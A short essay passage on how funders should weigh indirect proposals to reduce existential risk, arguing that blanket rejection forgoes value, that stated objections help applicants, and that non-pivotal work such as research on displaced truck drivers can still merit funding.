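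Rejecting every indirect argument can do more harm than funding some bad ones. Suppose a funder receives 100 indirect proposals, of which five would each lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and the rest would do nothing. Rejecting them all would forgo a reduction of 0.05 points, which would save an expected four million of the people alive today. If the checks let through four of the good proposals and ten of the useless ones, the funder would waste most of the grants but still lower the risk by 0.04 points. That could be excellent value, depending on what else the money could buy.

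Guarding can also stop people from improving their arguments. If the funder says only that the truck paper is "not pivotal", the applicant doesn't learn what is wrong with it. If the funder explains that truckers' pay is too small a part of the world economy, the applicant can look for evidence of a larger effect or choose a different subject. Explaining the objection also makes the funder more likely to find out if it is wrong.

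Work can be worth doing without being pivotal, though people may also hear "not pivotal" as "not worth doing". Arbital describes truckers losing their jobs and factory workers being crushed as bad in their own right. Someone who gave up useful medical research because it wouldn't decide humanity's future would have misunderstood the distinction.

If people come to think that only work on existential risk deserves funding, they will have more reason to strain for a connection to it. Research on truckers can deserve funding without one. Waschik and colleagues report a concern that drivers who lose their jobs may end up in worse-paid work, because driving pays better than most jobs that don't require an advanced degree. A labour ministry could fund the truck paper for that reason and judge it by whether it helped drivers find good jobs.
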